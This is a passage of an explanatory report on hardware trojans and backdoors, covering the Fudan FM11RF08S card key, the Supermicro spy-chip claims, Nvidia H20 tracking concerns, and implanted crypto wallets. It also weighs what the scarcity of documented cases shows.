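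The owner of a card normally chooses its keys, but the FM11RF08S also accepts a key that is the same on every card of that model. Anyone who knows this shared key can work out the owner's keys after a few minutes with the card. CyberInsider reports that Teuwen relied on extensive tests with a card-reading tool and on fuzzing, which means sending many unusual commands and watching for unexpected replies. The shared key has 48 bits, so trying every value at 1,000 a second would take almost 9,000 years. Teuwen instead exploited weaknesses in the card's encryption.

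The card would have passed a buyer's compatibility tests, which check that the owner's keys work but not that all other keys fail. Access with another key is unspecified behaviour for the buyer, but it would have violated a rule that access requires one of the owner's keys.

Of all the cases inside a chip, the FM11RF08S backdoor is the closest to a trojan. It meets two of the three conditions, because a chip doesn't accept an extra key unless somebody deliberately builds that function, and the buyers didn't know about it. The evidence on the third condition, malicious intent, is mixed. Security Affairs quotes the finding that older cards contained another backdoor key, common to several manufacturers. Competitors would have little reason to share a spying tool, which suggests a test function that they inherited or copied. But the FM11RF08S has a different key, which somebody must have chosen,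 so "forgotten debugging access" doesn't fit well either. Fudan does not appear to have explained the key in public.

### The Supermicro report

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had tiny chips added to server motherboards from the American company Supermicro. The boards had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. As lecture notes by Law at the University of South Australia summarise the claims, the chips looked like signal conditioning couplers, a common component, and held only a little code, which made the board contact outside computers and prepared the operating system to accept new code from them.

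Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who reported in December 2018 that they had found no malicious hardware on the boards they tested. Bloomberg stood by its report and published a longer one with more sources in 2021, but it still did not produce an altered board.

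Law notes that proofs of concept began to appear soon after the first report. These show that such an implant could work, but not that anybody put one on a Supermicro board. Unlike most allegations about trojans, this one should be easy to prove, because an extra component on a circuit board is visible under an X-ray or even a magnifying glass, and the servers supposedly went to many companies with capable security teams. Nobody has publicly shown such a board in eight years, so the story is probably wrong, at least in its main claims.

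Even if the story were true, the spy chip would have been added to a board. The chips that Supermicro had bought would have been unchanged, so verifying them would not have revealed the spy chip.

### Nvidia's H20 and location checks for AI chips

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over concerns that someone could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely. An AP story in Fortune (2025) says the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting material. CPO Magazine reports the regulator's information came from unspecified security experts in the United States. Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) connects the summons to a US proposal for tracking functions in advanced chips sold abroad.

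Nvidia told AP that its chips contain no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". It also argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that such controls shouldn't exist.

The regulator has not published any technical evidence, so the allegation remains unproven. But Nvidia's denial is also very hard for an outsider to verify. The H20's silicon die is about 814 square millimetres. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph the lowest layer, and the H20's features are much smaller. Inspectors might still miss a remote shutdown function, because it could be in the firmware.

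US lawmakers did introduce a chip-tracking proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. It is meant to help stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes as large-scale. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the tracking methods in the current draft: facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chips themselves. In November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill.

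One way to get a location from a chip is to send it a message and time the reply. If the reply takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance d from the sender satisfies

d ≤ v · t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another device closer to the sender could reply for it.

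The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's reaction in private discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster's account suggests that Nvidia could build chip tracking, but it isn't evidence that the H20 already has it.

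A location check that the law requires and the manual describes is not a trojan, because it isn't hidden. Verification can't distinguish it from a secret one, since in both cases the chip does what its designers specified. A Chinese buyer may not care much about the distinction, because they would own a chip that reports to someone else and would have to trust that it reports only its location.

### Spy chips in cryptocurrency wallets

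The clearest cases of malicious hardware on the market came in 2026, in hardware wallets, which are small devices that protect the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. During setup, a wallet shows a recovery phrase, and anyone who knows it can take the money.

Ledger, a French cryptocurrency wallet maker, confirmed in October that devices from CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in Southeast Asia, contained implants. The implant reads the recovery phrase off the screen and sends it over the mobile phone network, according to *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* (Martin, 2026). The thieves waited, then emptied the accounts on 9 October. The analytics firm Bitquery put the losses at about $102 million from 335 wallets, but Ledger has not verified either number, according to Onchain Diary's *The Ledger Supply-Chain Hack*.

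The implants left Ledger's security chip untouched, so altered wallets could still pass the company's authenticity check. People found the implants by taking wallets apart. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) reports that the hardware researcher Joe Grand had found some on devices from unauthorised sellers and told Ledger in March. A German customer reported implants in two wallets from a large electronics chain, and suspects that someone has compromised Ledger's own supply chain. Ledger has suggested that resellers bought from illegitimate sources or resold returned devices.

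Grand also examined two wallets from Ledger's competitor Trezor, both from unofficial sellers. According to *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы* (Antipov, 2026), criminals had replaced the main microcontroller in these wallets with one that ran their own firmware. When Trezor's software checked the firmware, the device presented a copy of the genuine version and then switched to the altered one. Its supposedly random recovery phrase was one of about twelve phrases that the criminals already knew.

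A suspicious owner could have caught this without opening the case, by setting up the device several times and checking for a repeated phrase. If the device picks among twelve phrases at random, five setups give a 62% chance of seeing a repeat, which a genuine wallet would practically never produce.

Sisejkovic and colleagues include swapping a chip during distribution as a route in their scores for trojans. Still, the criminals in these two cases bought or programmed ordinary parts and put them in the box, and no one has reported a change to a chip's design or silicon in either case.

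### Why would anyone attack the factory?

Sceptics can cite the wallet thefts, in which the thieves stole a large sum without altering any transistors. Factory trojans are also less useful to an attacker than their reputation suggests. To use A2, an attacker must first run a program on the machine, and a software bug can often give that program the same privileges with much less effort. The attacker can also replace a software exploit that stops working, but can't change a trojan once the chip is made. A foundry caught helping would risk losing its customers.

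Publicly documented cases were already rare long before that. Infosec Institute's *Hardware attacks, backdoors and electronic component qualification* quotes a White House cyber policy review as saying that "few documented examples exist of unambiguous, deliberate subversions". Grand's own talk, *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (Grand Idea Studio), describes hardware implants as much discussed but rarely seen in the wild.

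People who take the threat more seriously answer that an attack at the factory is feasible and that hardly anyone would notice. Communications of the ACM reports that nobody appears to have used A2's method outside the laboratory, but that no one can rule out a factory worker doing so. Researchers at Tallinn University of Technology played the part of a rogue engineer at a foundry and, once they had settled on a method, needed little more than an hour to put four trojans into a layout with everyday design software, according to SoS-VO's *The Threat of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than We Have Thought*. That hour doesn't cover other steps, such as getting the job, choosing a useful target and keeping colleagues from noticing. But it suggests that technical difficulty isn't what has prevented these attacks.

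Governments are also willing to tamper with hardware. *Interdiction in Practice Hardware Trojan Against a High-Security USB Flash Drive* (Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues, 2015) recalls how revelations about the NSA made the public aware of interdiction, the interception of deliveries to add backdoors. The researchers demonstrated it by putting a trojan into the FPGA of a commercial drive. This supports both sides, because it shows that states have a motive to tamper with hardware but can do so more easily during delivery than at the factory.

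The danger therefore depends on the target. An attacker who wants passwords or money has easier options than a hardware trojan. Most of those options don't work against a weapon system that never connects to a network and runs only carefully checked software. The Defense Science Board worried about such systems in 2005, and the sceptics' argument about software is weakest for them.

### What the lack of findings can show

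A good trojan leaves no trace, so a few could be on the market undetected, but that is not evidence that they exist. The more likely it is that someone would have found a trojan and announced it if one existed, the more the lack of findings should reassure people.

Very few chips get the inspection needed to find a trojan. Puschner and colleagues compared four chips with their layouts and found no trojan added at the factory. The formula for sampling a batch of chips also applies to designs. Even if those four were chosen at random and the inspection missed nothing, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that foundries have altered at most 53% of designs. Four inspections are too few to rule out trojans in half of all designs, although so high a rate is implausible.

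Others may have inspected many more chips without publishing the results. Suppose, generously, that each design on the market has a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone inspects it well enough to find a trojan and publishes the result. Suppose also that a person starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that foundries have altered a certain number of designs and an 80% chance that they have altered none. The table shows how far the lack of published trojan finds should lower that 20%.

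| Altered designs, if there are any | Chance that someone would have exposed at least one | Belief after no findings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 18.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.4% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1.2% |

The starting figures are invented, but other starting figures give the same pattern. The lack of reported trojans is good evidence that there aren't thousands of altered designs, but almost no evidence that there aren't ten. It is even weaker evidence if the foundry altered only one batch for one customer, or if a company or intelligence agency that found a trojan would keep it secret.

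The chance of finding a trojan also depends on how the attacker uses it. If it steals from thousands of people, some of the victims will investigate, but a trojan saved for a war has no victims until the attacker uses it.

The discoveries so far also reflect how people search more than what chips on the market contain. Researchers found the hidden access in the ProASIC3, the VIA processors and the Fudan cards by sending commands to finished chips and studying the replies. That works well for debugging features, which have to respond to commands. It would probably miss a trojan with a 64-bit trigger, and it can't detect a change in doping. Wallet owners could find the implants by opening the device with a screwdriver, but to find an altered gate in the security chip they would have needed an electron microscope and the chip's layout.
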